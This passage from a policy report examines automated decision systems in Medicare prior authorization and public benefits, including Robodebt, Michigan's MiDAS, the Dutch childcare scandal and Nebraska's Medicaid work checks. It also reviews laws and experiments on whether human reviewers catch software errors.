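Prior authorization can burden patients even when care is approved. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who drives two and a half hours to Oklahoma City every quarter for an epidural. When he arrived in February, he learned that he now needed approval and had to return about a month later, which meant ten hours of driving for one injection. A doctor in New Jersey told Tahir that one of her patients had gone to hospital for more expensive care before approval came. CMS's payment formula would not count a cost like that, because it treats the whole benchmark as money saved whenever a denial stands, whatever care the patient gets instead.

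These records are good evidence that the launch went badly, but they don't show how often the vendors were wrong. EFF asked for any tests of the software for accuracy, bias or invented facts. Its list of documents released so far includes the vendors' applications and the rules for auditing vendors, but nothing identified as the results of such a test. CMS could answer much of the question by publishing its audit results for each vendor.

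### Fewer procedures, but which ones?

On 26 October 2026, Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett published a study in *JAMA* with better evidence of the trial's overall effect. They used electronic health records to compare traditional Medicare patients in the six states with those in the rest of the country, from two years before the launch to six months after it. Relative to the other states, epidural injections fell by 15 percent and the other targeted services by about 20 percent, according to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*.

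As a check, Neprash and Barnett looked at services that CMS had planned to include in the trial but never did, and found no statistically significant change in their use. If something other than the trial had caused the fall, use of these services would probably have fallen too. But Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, reports that in the raw figures their use fell by 2 percent in the six states and rose by 5 percent elsewhere. That gap may be chance, but it could also mean that the trial caused somewhat less of the fall than the headline figures suggest.

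The effect on epidurals shrank from 21 percent in the first quarter to 9 percent in the second, as one would expect if backlogs and confusion caused much of the early fall. The effect on the other services shrank only from 21 to 18 percent, so delay at the launch is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Doctors may also have learned to write requests that meet the criteria. If so, Medicare could end up with a lot of extra paperwork and, as Barnett suggested, relatively little change in who gets care.

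Neprash and Barnett could not tell whether the missing procedures were wasteful or necessary. A fall in use also doesn't show how many patients a vendor refused, since some doctors may have stopped asking for approval and some patients may have postponed treatment. Data from Ohio could help separate these explanations. If use fell as much there as elsewhere in the months when Innovaccer was approving everything, delay and paperwork, rather than denials, probably caused much of the drop.

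The trial also cannot show what AI contributes, because CMS introduced prior authorization, AI and payment by results at the same time in the same states. Its regional contractors already handle prior authorization for a few other services, so CMS could have had them review the same 13 services in some other states without using AI or receiving a share of the savings. Comparing those states with the current six would have shown whether the vendors were faster or stricter than the contractors, and auditing both groups' decisions would have shown which made fewer mistakes.

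CMS does not appear to have published figures for savings or overall approval rates. Democratic lawmakers wrote to the agency in June asking for data on how well the programme works, according to Bloomberg Law's *Democrats Press Oz for Transparency on AI Medicare Denials* (2026). Under its timetable, CMS could begin calculating vendors' first-quarter payments in late July. Those payments would not be a reliable measure of savings because they are based on assumed costs and exclude patients whose doctors never requested approval.

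### Action in Congress

In May 2026, GAO concluded that the notice establishing WISeR was a rule, which CMS should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. The health department, CMS's parent, had argued that the notice was only guidance. The decision did not stop the trial, but it let opponents use a fast-track procedure for repealing rules. Democrats in both chambers introduced repeal resolutions a week later, as Fierce Healthcare's *House and Senate Democrats move to overturn CMS’ WISeR* reported. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46, along party lines, against taking up its version.

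Some Republicans also oppose the trial. In June the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would have banned federal funding for WISeR or any similar programme in traditional Medicare. The bill stalled, and Congress passed a stopgap law that left the trial running. That law expires on 11 December 2026, which gives opponents another chance to attach a ban to a spending bill. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January, and a House Democratic task force has recommended ending the programme.

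A CMS planning document from June 2025 lists services that the agency could add to the trial in later years if it survives, including cancer treatment, MRI scans, air ambulances and drugs without publicly available coverage criteria. CMS defends WISeR partly on the grounds that it excludes care that would be dangerous to delay and covers only services with public criteria. Some of these additions would remove those protections, and an 83-day wait would do far more harm to a patient with cancer than to most people now in the trial.

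## Automated eligibility and fraud checks in public benefits

Insurers mostly use software to review one treatment at a time. Governments also use it to decide how much help people get, whether they stay in a programme, and whether they must repay money they received years ago. A mistake can cost someone their whole income, and an agency that applies a faulty rule to everybody can repeat the mistake thousands of times before a court or journalist finds it.

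### Arkansas's formula for home care

Arkansas's Medicaid programme pays carers to help disabled people wash, dress and eat at home. Until 2016, a nurse visited each person and decided how many hours of help to allow. The state then adopted an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs), which used answers to a standard questionnaire to place each person in a group with a set number of hours.

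Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid of Arkansas lawyer who challenged the change, said about half of the people in the programme had their care cut (KHOZ's *Lawsuit for in-home care in Arkansas, including Yellville woman, continues*). The plaintiffs alleged that their hours fell by an average of 43 percent (Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, 2017), equivalent to a cut from 40 hours a week to about 23.

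Some of the cuts were mistakes that came to light during the litigation. Colin Lecher reported in *The Verge* in 2018 that a software vendor had used a version of the algorithm that didn't account for diabetes properly. Because of a separate coding error, the algorithm mishandled cerebral palsy and gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few. The questionnaire could also produce misleading data. One assessor wrote that a person had no foot problems because the person was an amputee.

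Nobody could have spotted the coding errors from a letter announcing fewer hours of care. Correcting the errors would not have restored everyone's hours, because the state had also set the number of hours for each group.

In May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen found that the state had not properly told the public what it was changing, and barred it from using RUGs until it did, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*. The department won approval for an emergency rule later the same week (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care*, 2018). Griffen then held it in contempt for continuing to use the algorithm, as Davis reported in *DHS found in contempt over rule changes*. Lawyers can win a case about notice, as they did here, without proving that an algorithm measures need badly, but the agency can then comply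 by announcing the same algorithm properly.

In 2019, Arkansas replaced RUGs with a simpler system that found 30 percent of people in the programme ineligible for any care, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by advocates who fought the cuts. Many lost their care before they could appeal. Three people who had appealed immediately but still went without care for several months received $120,000 each in a settlement (Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case*, 2023). Money can't make up for months without help getting out of bed, so it is especially important that this kind of benefit continues during an appeal.

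### Automatic fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The software compared what claimants and employers had reported, and sent the claimant a questionnaire when the two disagreed. If the claimant didn't reply within ten days, MiDAS recorded a finding of fraud, according to a federal appeals court's description in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). The agency could then demand the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount.

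Fraud means that a claimant knowingly misled the agency. A mismatch between two records doesn't prove that, since the employer may have made the mistake. An unanswered letter doesn't prove it either. MiDAS searched six years of old claims (Michigan Public, 2017), so many of the people it wrote to had probably moved or stopped checking their online accounts. A man named Vela told Michigan Public (2022) that the agency had sent his notice to the wrong address. The agency eventually claimed he owed more than $25,000 and took money from his wages, and he worked 12-hour days to cope.

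The agency later reviewed its own fraud findings. The best-known result comes from the blog Boing Boing (2016), which reported that more than 20,000 findings, 93 percent of those reviewed by then, were false. Another 30,000 cases still awaited review. Robert Charette reported fuller results in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018. MiDAS was wrong in 85 percent of the 40,195 findings it made alone, and 44 percent of the 22,589 findings that involved staff were also wrong. Staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so the difference doesn't measure exactly how much they helped. An agency that is wrong in 44 percent of its fraud findings should not be making them. Some of the claimants wrongly found to have committed fraud may still have been overpaid through an honest mistake.

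By December 2016, Michigan had refunded $5.4 million to 2,571 people, or about $2,100 each. It resisted paying more for the harm. A class action that began in 2015 ended in January 2024, when a judge approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people (Carr, 2024, in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). That is about $6,700 each before lawyers' fees. The state had wrongly accused about 40,000 people, so most got no share. According to Bridge Michigan, the state acknowledged that nobody had double-checked the computer's findings.

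### Robodebt and averaged income

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for welfare overpayments. Entitlement depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records often covered a whole year. When a claimant didn't supply payslips, the scheme divided the yearly total evenly across the fortnights.

Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and earns nothing for the next 13. She claims benefits only while she is out of work. Under a simplified version of the real rules, the full benefit is $700 a fortnight and falls by 60 cents for every dollar she earns above $150. She truthfully reports no earnings and receives $700 each fortnight, or $9,100 in total.

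Averaging spreads her $26,000 over all 26 fortnights and records $1,000 in each. On that figure, her entitlement while unemployed was:

700 − 0.6 × (1,000 − 150) = $190 a fortnight

The program therefore calculates that the government overpaid her by $510 a fortnight and bills her for $6,630, although she owes nothing. The same false record implies that she could have received $190 a fortnight while she was working, but the program gives her no credit for that money because she made no claim in those months.

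Averaging income across fortnights gives the right answer when someone earns the same amount in each one. The method therefore did the most damage to people with casual or seasonal work, who are also more likely to need benefits for part of the year. Robodebt used the average as evidence of a debt, and people had to find payslips from years earlier to disprove it. Staff might reasonably have used the average to decide whose payslips to request.

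Complaints were widespread by early 2017, and that year a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that averaging could not by itself prove a debt. The government did not appeal, and it kept using the method. Carney's level of the tribunal did not publish its rulings, so other claimants could not easily use them. The government conceded that the method was unlawful only in November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by a claimant, Deanna Amato.

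A Royal Commission reported in July 2023 that Australia's Robodebt scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the income rules in the Social Security Act, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the Commission's description of the scheme as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

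The government agreed in 2020 to repay $751 million and add $112 million in interest (The Conversation). It also cancelled unpaid debts, but it did not compensate anyone for the distress. Lawyers reopened the case after the Royal Commission, arguing that its report revealed new evidence that senior officials had misused their powers. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another $475 million in compensation (SBS). Late registration for a share closed on 15 May 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, more than a decade after the scheme began.

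### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance and checks later whether parents were entitled to it. From 2013 it used a risk model to score applications, and staff examined those with the highest scores. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the staff who examined applications did not learn why the model had selected them.

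Being selected was so dangerous because of how officials recovered money. Suppose a mother's childcare costs €15,000 a year and the benefit covers 80 percent, leaving her to pay €3,000, but she pays only €2,700. A proportionate recalculation would give her 80 percent of the €14,700 actually spent, or €11,760, and she would have to return €240. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she had failed to meet a condition and had to return the full €12,000. A missing document could have the same result. The highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019.

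Parents and their lawyers fought individual cases for years before journalists and members of parliament exposed the pattern. In December 2020, a parliamentary inquiry condemned the tax authority, the courts and parliament itself, and the government resigned a month later.

The biased selection model and the disproportionate recovery rule were separate faults that did much more harm together. Choosing families at random would have removed the discrimination in who faced a check, but the recovery rule would still have ruined the families chosen. With a proportionate rule, the tax authority would still have investigated foreign parents more often because of the biased model, but it would have sent them small bills for small mistakes.

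The Dutch government had assessed all of the roughly 69,000 applications for redress by the end of 2025. According to its answers to parliament, affected parents had by then received about €40,400 on average, and a family that used every scheme had received about €117,500 in money and support, excluding compensation for additional losses. That compensation is taking longer. Another 286 parents applied for it in April and May 2026, after the deadline, and the government said it would weigh the circumstances before rejecting late applications. Children, former partners and bereaved relatives have separate schemes (Dutch Ministry of Finance, 2026).

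### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Many agencies have never checked whether their fraud software is biased. Rotterdam told the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports that it had not tested whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups too often, and France's family-benefits agency had never audited its own model for bias, according to the newsroom's *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that Rotterdam could have identified its model's biases before launch by examining the categories built into it.

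Amsterdam tested its welfare model, Smart Check, for bias. The model used 15 pieces of information to pick out new welfare applications that might need investigation, and an employee then examined them (Dutch Algorithm Register). The city left nationality and gender out of the inputs, but tests showed that the model still wrongly flagged people from migrant backgrounds more often than others. Developers then changed how much weight the model gave to different cases in the training data, which reduced the gap.

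The city then tried the model on live applications in 2023. It now wrongly flagged women more often than men, and the gap by nationality had reversed, with Dutch applicants wrongly flagged more often than others. The model was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation, and Amsterdam abandoned it. MIT Technology Review, which obtained versions of the model and the pilot data with Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*, concluded that the system had still been neither fair nor effective.

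Reweighting can fail in this way because it corrects a model's behaviour on old cases, and new applicants may differ from them. Caseworkers had also chosen to investigate those old cases, so those cases were not a fair sample of applicants.

Fairness between groups can also mean more than one thing. Suppose 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 foreign applicants apply, and 100 of the Dutch and 200 of the foreign applications need investigation. A model catches 80 percent of these in each group and wrongly flags 20 percent of everyone else. Innocent applicants in both groups therefore face the same risk of being flagged. But 180 of the 260 flags on Dutch applicants are wrong (69 percent), compared with 160 of the 320 on foreign applicants (50 percent). If developers equalised those two percentages, innocent applicants in the two groups would face different risks. Amsterdam had to choose which kind of fairness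 it wanted, because technical skill could not have removed the conflict between them.

Caseworkers may be just as biased as the model, so ending the pilot did not necessarily make selection fairer. Still, Amsterdam had said in advance that it would judge the system on the pilot. It measured the results by group, and when they were bad, it stopped without a lawsuit forcing it to.

### Tennessee's eligibility system

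The dispute in Tennessee was over whether people had Medicaid at all, not how much care they got, as in Arkansas. In March 2019, Tennessee began using TEDS, a computerised system operated by the consulting firm Deloitte. TEDS combines data about a household, determines who is eligible and produces the notices.

In August 2024 a federal judge ruled in favour of people who had lost coverage. *Case Explainer* (Grusin and Edwards, 2024), a summary by lawyers on the winning side, describes faults in TEDS, in its notices and in access to the hearings the law requires after a wrongful termination. The state's Medicaid director blamed inaccurate data, worker error and system defects, according to the National Center for Law and Economic Justice's *Federal court*. In one case the state mistakenly mailed paperwork to a horse pasture.

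Faults like these make one another worse. If TEDS drops an eligible child because of a data error, a clear notice and a prompt hearing let her mother see what went wrong and get it fixed. If the notice goes to the wrong address, the mother may not learn that her child has lost coverage until she is at the pharmacy. The judge wrote in the *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) that poor and disabled residents "should not require luck, perseverance, or zealous lawyering" to get benefits they are entitled to.

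Tennessee's trouble came only partly from the new system. A 2019 newspaper investigation found that at least 220,000 children had lost coverage or were at risk of losing it, largely because the state relied on paper forms sent by post.

### Checking Medicaid work requirements

States now have to build a much larger set of checks. Under a 2025 federal law, many adults on Medicaid must work, study or volunteer for 80 hours a month, or earn at least $580 a month. Parents of young children, people with serious illnesses and some other groups are exempt. The law takes effect in January 2027, but Nebraska started early, applying the rules to new applicants from 1 May 2026 and to existing members from 1 July.

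To check whether people meet Medicaid work rules, Nebraska first looks for evidence in databases, including Medicaid claims and records held by credit rating agencies (KFF Health News' *Trump's Medicaid Work Mandate Debuting in Nebraska to Much Dismay*). Only if it doesn't find enough does the state ask the person for proof, which must be sent within 30 days to avoid losing coverage (PBS's *As states face stricter Medicaid work requirements, Nebraska is an early test*). The state's Medicaid director said it could check about 74 percent of people automatically, according to Becker's *Nebraska begins Medicaid purge as work rules kick in*. About 70,000 people are subject to the rules, so roughly 18,000 would have to send proof.

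The first results, released in September, showed that at least 1,090 people had lost coverage or failed to get it, according to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Nebraska Releases First Data on Medicaid Work Reporting Requirement* (2026). Of the existing members who lost coverage, 92 percent had not provided information the state requested. Another 4,434 applicants were turned down for "any other reason", a category that could include many more paperwork failures.

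The state calls the launch very successful. Its spokesman said that 86 percent of affected applicants met the requirement or were exempt and that 93 percent of existing members kept their coverage (NPR's *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules*, 2026). These figures don't contradict the critics' figures. If 7 percent of all 70,000 people lost coverage in the first round of checks, that would be 4,900 people, though some would have lost it anyway, for instance because their income had risen.

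Galewitz (2026), in *It's the Paperwork, Not the Work, Causing Enrollees To Lose Medicaid*, blames paperwork for Medicaid coverage losses. That is probably right, but a missing form doesn't prove that someone was eligible. Some people may not have replied because they knew they didn't qualify or had found other insurance.

Evidence from Arkansas, which tried a similar requirement in 2018, supports the critics. About 18,000 people lost coverage within months. In 2019, Benjamin Sommers and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that more than 95 percent of the people the policy targeted already met the requirement or should have been exempt, and that employment did not rise.

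Nebraska's own data show that automatic checks work best for income. Of the 2,449 members who kept coverage because of a qualifying activity, 97 percent qualified through their income. Employers report wages to databases, but a food bank probably doesn't report its volunteers' hours. As with insurance software that only approves requests, people without complete records have to prove they qualify, even if they are just as entitled.

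People who have recently fallen ill may also be among the easiest for the software to miss, because a new diagnosis may not appear in claims data until a doctor has billed for it. Eli McCreary, a 64-year-old in Omaha, learned in June that he had kidney cancer. He told NPR that a hospital then informed him that he no longer had Medicaid, and that a call-centre worker said he had not met the work requirement. He cancelled a scan and put off a cancer appointment, and lost a month as a result.

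The effects of Medicaid work requirements will be hard to track. Enrolment data for the affected group in Nebraska come out about six months late, according to Georgetown Center for Children and Families, although the state's Medicaid insurers know promptly which members they have lost. Montana began enforcing the requirements on 1 October, and patients were confused (Bolton, 2026, *Montana starts enforcing Medicaid work requirements on Oct 1. Patients are confused*). Six states plan to use AI to process documents and match data (CBS News).

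On 13 November CMS allowed states to delay refusals until the end of June 2027. States have until 11 December to decide. Those that accept must still assess everyone, but they may not drop or refuse people solely for failing the work test. CMS also urged states to check how their systems handle missing, outdated or conflicting data. The delay is an unusually good opportunity to do that. A state could record whom its system would have dropped, contact a random sample of them, and learn how many were eligible before anyone loses coverage for failing the test.

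### Would better software have helped?

Some of the harm came from faulty software and some from the policies it carried out. If Arkansas's program had worked as officials intended, the people with diabetes and cerebral palsy would have received the hours the formula allowed, but many others would still have lost care. In Tennessee, working software would probably have prevented much of the harm. Robodebt's program did its arithmetic correctly, and Michigan's presumably did too. Both would have made false accusations even with perfect software, because officials had decided that averaged income could prove a debt in Robodebt and that a failure to respond could prove fraud in Michigan.

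The software still mattered because it let officials make bad decisions with little effort. Before Robodebt, Australian staff handled about 20,000 suspected overpayments a year. At its height, the automated scheme sent about 20,000 letters a week. Staff who had to request payslips for each case could not have made the same mistake at that speed, and some would have noticed that the debts were wrong.

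Under Medicaid's work requirements, better software would protect people who work or are exempt, but it would not help those who can't find a job and have no exemption, because Congress decided that they should lose coverage. Supporters argue that the rules will move people into work and save the federal government $325 billion over ten years (Tradeoffs' *Meet the Man Launching Trump’s Medicaid Work Requirements Months Early*, 2026). An accurate database can't resolve whether those are good reasons to withdraw someone's health insurance, but it would make the policy's real effects easier to see, because the people who lost coverage would be the ones Congress meant to exclude.

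### Automatic enrolment and renewal

Agencies can use the same kind of data to give people benefits without making them ask. Fifteen states use income data from food aid to enrol people in Medicaid or renew their coverage, according to KFF. Of the people whose Medicaid Nebraska renewed in September 2025, before the work rules took effect, 88 percent were not asked for any documents, up from an average of 69 percent over the previous six months (KFF's *A Closer Look at Nebraska*). After a plant closed in Dawson County, the state also automatically exempted everyone who had lived there since February 2026 from the work rules, without requiring them to prove that jobs were scarce.

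Massachusetts used to automatically enrol some low-income people in a free health plan if they qualified but did not choose one. In 2010 it stopped, and they had to pick a plan themselves. Mark Shepard and Myles Wagner found in *Do Ordeals Work for Selection Markets?* that this extra step cut enrolment by 33 percent. The people it excluded were disproportionately young, healthy and poor. Healthy members keep the average cost of insurance down, and they may still need a hospital next month. This weakens the argument, sometimes made in defence of paperwork, that it screens out people who don't need the benefit.

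Under "express lane" enrolment, states accept another programme's finding that a child's family has a low income. Fredric Blavin and colleagues compared states that adopted it with states that did not and estimated that it raised children's Medicaid enrolment by between 4 and 7.3 percent. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial because the states chose whether to adopt it.

Neither study measured false approvals, which automatic renewal can cause. An enrollee may have moved away or found a better-paid job since the data were collected, and a state that pays private Medicaid plans by the month will keep paying for them even if they never see a doctor.

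Suppose a state automatically renews coverage for 100,000 people for six months, 3 percent of them no longer qualify, and each costs $500 a month. The state wastes $9 million on 3,000 ineligible people. If it instead demands documents from everyone, and 10 percent of the 97,000 eligible people fail to return them, 9,700 people wrongly lose coverage. This also cuts spending by about $29 million, so an official who looked only at the budget would count these wrongful losses of coverage as a saving.

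## What human reviewers add

Insurers, Medicare's vendors and many benefit agencies say that a person, not their software, makes the final decision to refuse. Lawmakers in the United States and Europe increasingly require this. The requirement protects people only if reviewers notice when the software is wrong. In experiments, reviewers often miss the software's errors, although they do much better under some conditions.

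### US rules on who may refuse care

Since January 2024, Medicare Advantage plans have had to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances, even when they use algorithms. A physician or other professional with relevant expertise must review these decisions, according to KLRD's *Briefing Book 2026* (2026), a guide for Kansas legislators. An insurer therefore can't stop paying for the woman with the broken hip just because similar patients usually leave on day 17. But the rule sets no minimum time for this review.

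Several states have written their own versions. California's law, in force since January 2025, forbids insurers to use AI as the sole means of denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, must make the final decision. Arizona requires a health care provider to review a request or claim independently before the insurer denies it, and forbids relying solely on any other source, which seems to cover a paper checklist as well as an AI system. Illinois allows only a "clinical peer" to refuse care as medically unnecessary, and rules out the sole use of an automated process, as KFF reports. Texas is stricter, barring insurers from using AI to make adverse determinations of medical necessity and allowing it only for administrative support or fraud detection.

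Suppose a program recommends refusing the woman's nursing-facility stay, and a physician skims its summary and signs. In California or Illinois, the insurer could argue that the program was not the sole basis for the refusal, because a qualified professional agreed with the recommendation. In Arizona, the dispute would be about whether the physician's review was independent. The insurer would have the most trouble in Texas, because a recommendation to refuse care is hard to present as administrative support.

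Utah has come closest to addressing this problem directly. From January 2027, professionals there who refuse care must base the decision on their own medical judgment, independent of AI recommendations, according to *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026). Georgia's new law expressly lets AI take part in the decision, as long as a licensed provider reviews and approves any denial. Washington will require insurers to report how many prior authorization requests they denied with the help of AI.

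Most of these laws cover only denials based on medical necessity. An insurer may not need a clinician's review if it refuses a request on the grounds that the plan excludes the treatment, even if a software error led it to that conclusion. State laws also generally don't apply to self-funded employer plans.

### Europe and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it with safeguards, or the person has explicitly agreed to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

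The word "solely" leaves a loophole, because an organisation could pay a clerk to approve everything the computer produces. A case involving SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, partly closed it. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for the data it held, it told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the inputs and their weights secret. SCHUFA also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers decided whether to lend.

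The EU's highest court, the CJEU, rejected that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), holding that the term "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a score. SCHUFA plainly calculated its scores automatically, and the score affected OQ significantly because lenders drew strongly on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse loans to consumers "in almost all cases". The CJEU was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank usually couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

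SCHUFA's scoring was therefore unlawful unless an exception applied, and the German court still had to decide whether German law provided a valid one. Article 22 also applies when a person issues the refusal, if that person nearly always follows the score.

The judgment doesn't specify what percentage of the time a lender must follow a score before the score counts as the decision. A commentary in Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the CJEU relied on the German court's description of how lenders behaved. If a bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores, the score has probably determined the result. If the bank also looks at payslips and refuses 60, this is less clear. Records of how often staff depart from the software could therefore determine the outcome of a case.

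The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, the proposal would replace a prohibition with a conditional permission and let companies treat automation as necessary for a contract even when a person could have made the same decision. The Council, which represents EU governments, appeared to drop these changes in an early draft, and EDRi welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the Council agreed its negotiating position in October 2026 and will next negotiate with the Parliament.

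The EU's AI Act addresses the problem through software design. It classes as high-risk programs that assess eligibility for public benefits and healthcare or score people's credit. Under Article 14 (current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*), companies must supply such systems in a form that lets a person understand their limits, override their output, stop them and "remain aware" of automation bias. These duties will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027, after a postponement described in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

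Making reviewers aware of automation bias is a weak remedy, and Article 14 of the AI Act places that duty mainly on the company that supplies the system. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the organisation using the system controls many causes of the bias, such as workload and training. A separate article requires that organisation to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but doesn't mention automation bias. Enforcement would also be difficult because a single bad decision rarely proves that the software swayed the reviewer. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on experts who examine working conditions and records such as the time spent on each case.

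### How wrong advice affects medical readers

The clearest estimates of automation bias come from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspicion of cancer. The radiologists believed a new AI product was suggesting a rating for each one. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

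| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced radiologists still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The experiment may exaggerate the everyday risk, since a hospital would probably notice and stop using a product that was wrong 30 percent of the time. But rarer errors might be easier to miss.

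In another experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. Inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings when they worked alone, but in only 7 of 30 when the software had falsely marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. Nine readers are too few to establish that experts are immune to automation bias, and Dratsch's results suggest they are not.

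In a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals, correct AI support made an accurate decision far more likely, while wrong support made participants less accurate than they were with none, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Physicians using a newer system, an advanced language model, still showed significant automation bias in a randomised trial cited in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*.

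None of these experiments used insurance reviewers, who read files rather than scans and often know what their employer would prefer, but the figures can still illustrate the stakes. In the earlier example, software flagged 925 requests, 475 of them wrongly. If reviewers working alone would recognise 80 percent of the 475 as justified, 95 patients would receive false denials. If a recommendation to refuse cut that rate to 45 percent, roughly the drop among the most experienced radiologists, about 261 would. A biased reviewer can still be worth having, because without review all 475 would be refused. But in this case review would remove fewer than half of the errors, so a regulator could not assume that it had removed most of them.

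### Officials, lenders and recruiters

People outside medicine don't always defer to software. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with information that gave reason to doubt it. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. In the second experiment, with members of the public, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the person it concerned. The civil servants did not do this, perhaps because the childcare benefits scandal had recently made them more alert to discrimination. Friso Selten and colleagues found that Dutch police officers trusted a mock AI system more when it agreed with their own professional judgment, and that explanations of its advice made no difference.

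This selective agreement makes errors harder to catch. A reviewer who already suspects a claimant of cheating will find a high fraud score convincing, and the second opinion adds confidence without adding much information.

The European Commission study *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory system. The 1,411 participants worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much borrowed money to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

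A third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The two systems influenced choices equally. Professionals who decided alone slightly favoured women. Those who used the fair system showed no such preference, while those who used the generic one discriminated against women and Italians. The fair system did not remove the professionals' own nationality bias.

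Participants did not follow either system closely. When an applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as aversion to algorithms, not automation bias. But weak influence can still do a lot of harm. If a system changes 5 of every 100 decisions, and nearly all the changes go against women, an employer that makes 10,000 decisions will wrong several hundred women.

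The researchers had also warned participants that relying on the generic system might lead them to discriminate, but participants followed it no less than the fair one. This casts some doubt on a law under which reviewers should remain aware of a system's influence, although the warning was about discrimination, not automation bias. In interviews afterwards, some participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the software.

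### Overrides in working systems

Experiments last an hour or so, while a benefits clerk may see the same program's output every day for years. In 2014, Poland introduced a system that used a computerised interview to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change a person's profile, but did so in 0.58 percent of cases, according to figures obtained by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group. The foundation's researchers attributed this to lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective. Poland abandoned the system in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the way the government had set it up.

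A low rate of changes can be consistent with careful review, because a very accurate system would need few corrections. But it also limits how many errors clerks could have corrected. If the system misplaced 5 percent of people, clerks who changed 0.58 percent of profiles corrected at most about one error in nine. The official figure would understate clerks' influence if they learned which answers produced which profile and adjusted the interview, as they could have done.

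Evidence from a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is more encouraging. Staff there use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault made the system display some wrong scores, which let Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues compare how staff responded to correct and incorrect ones. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

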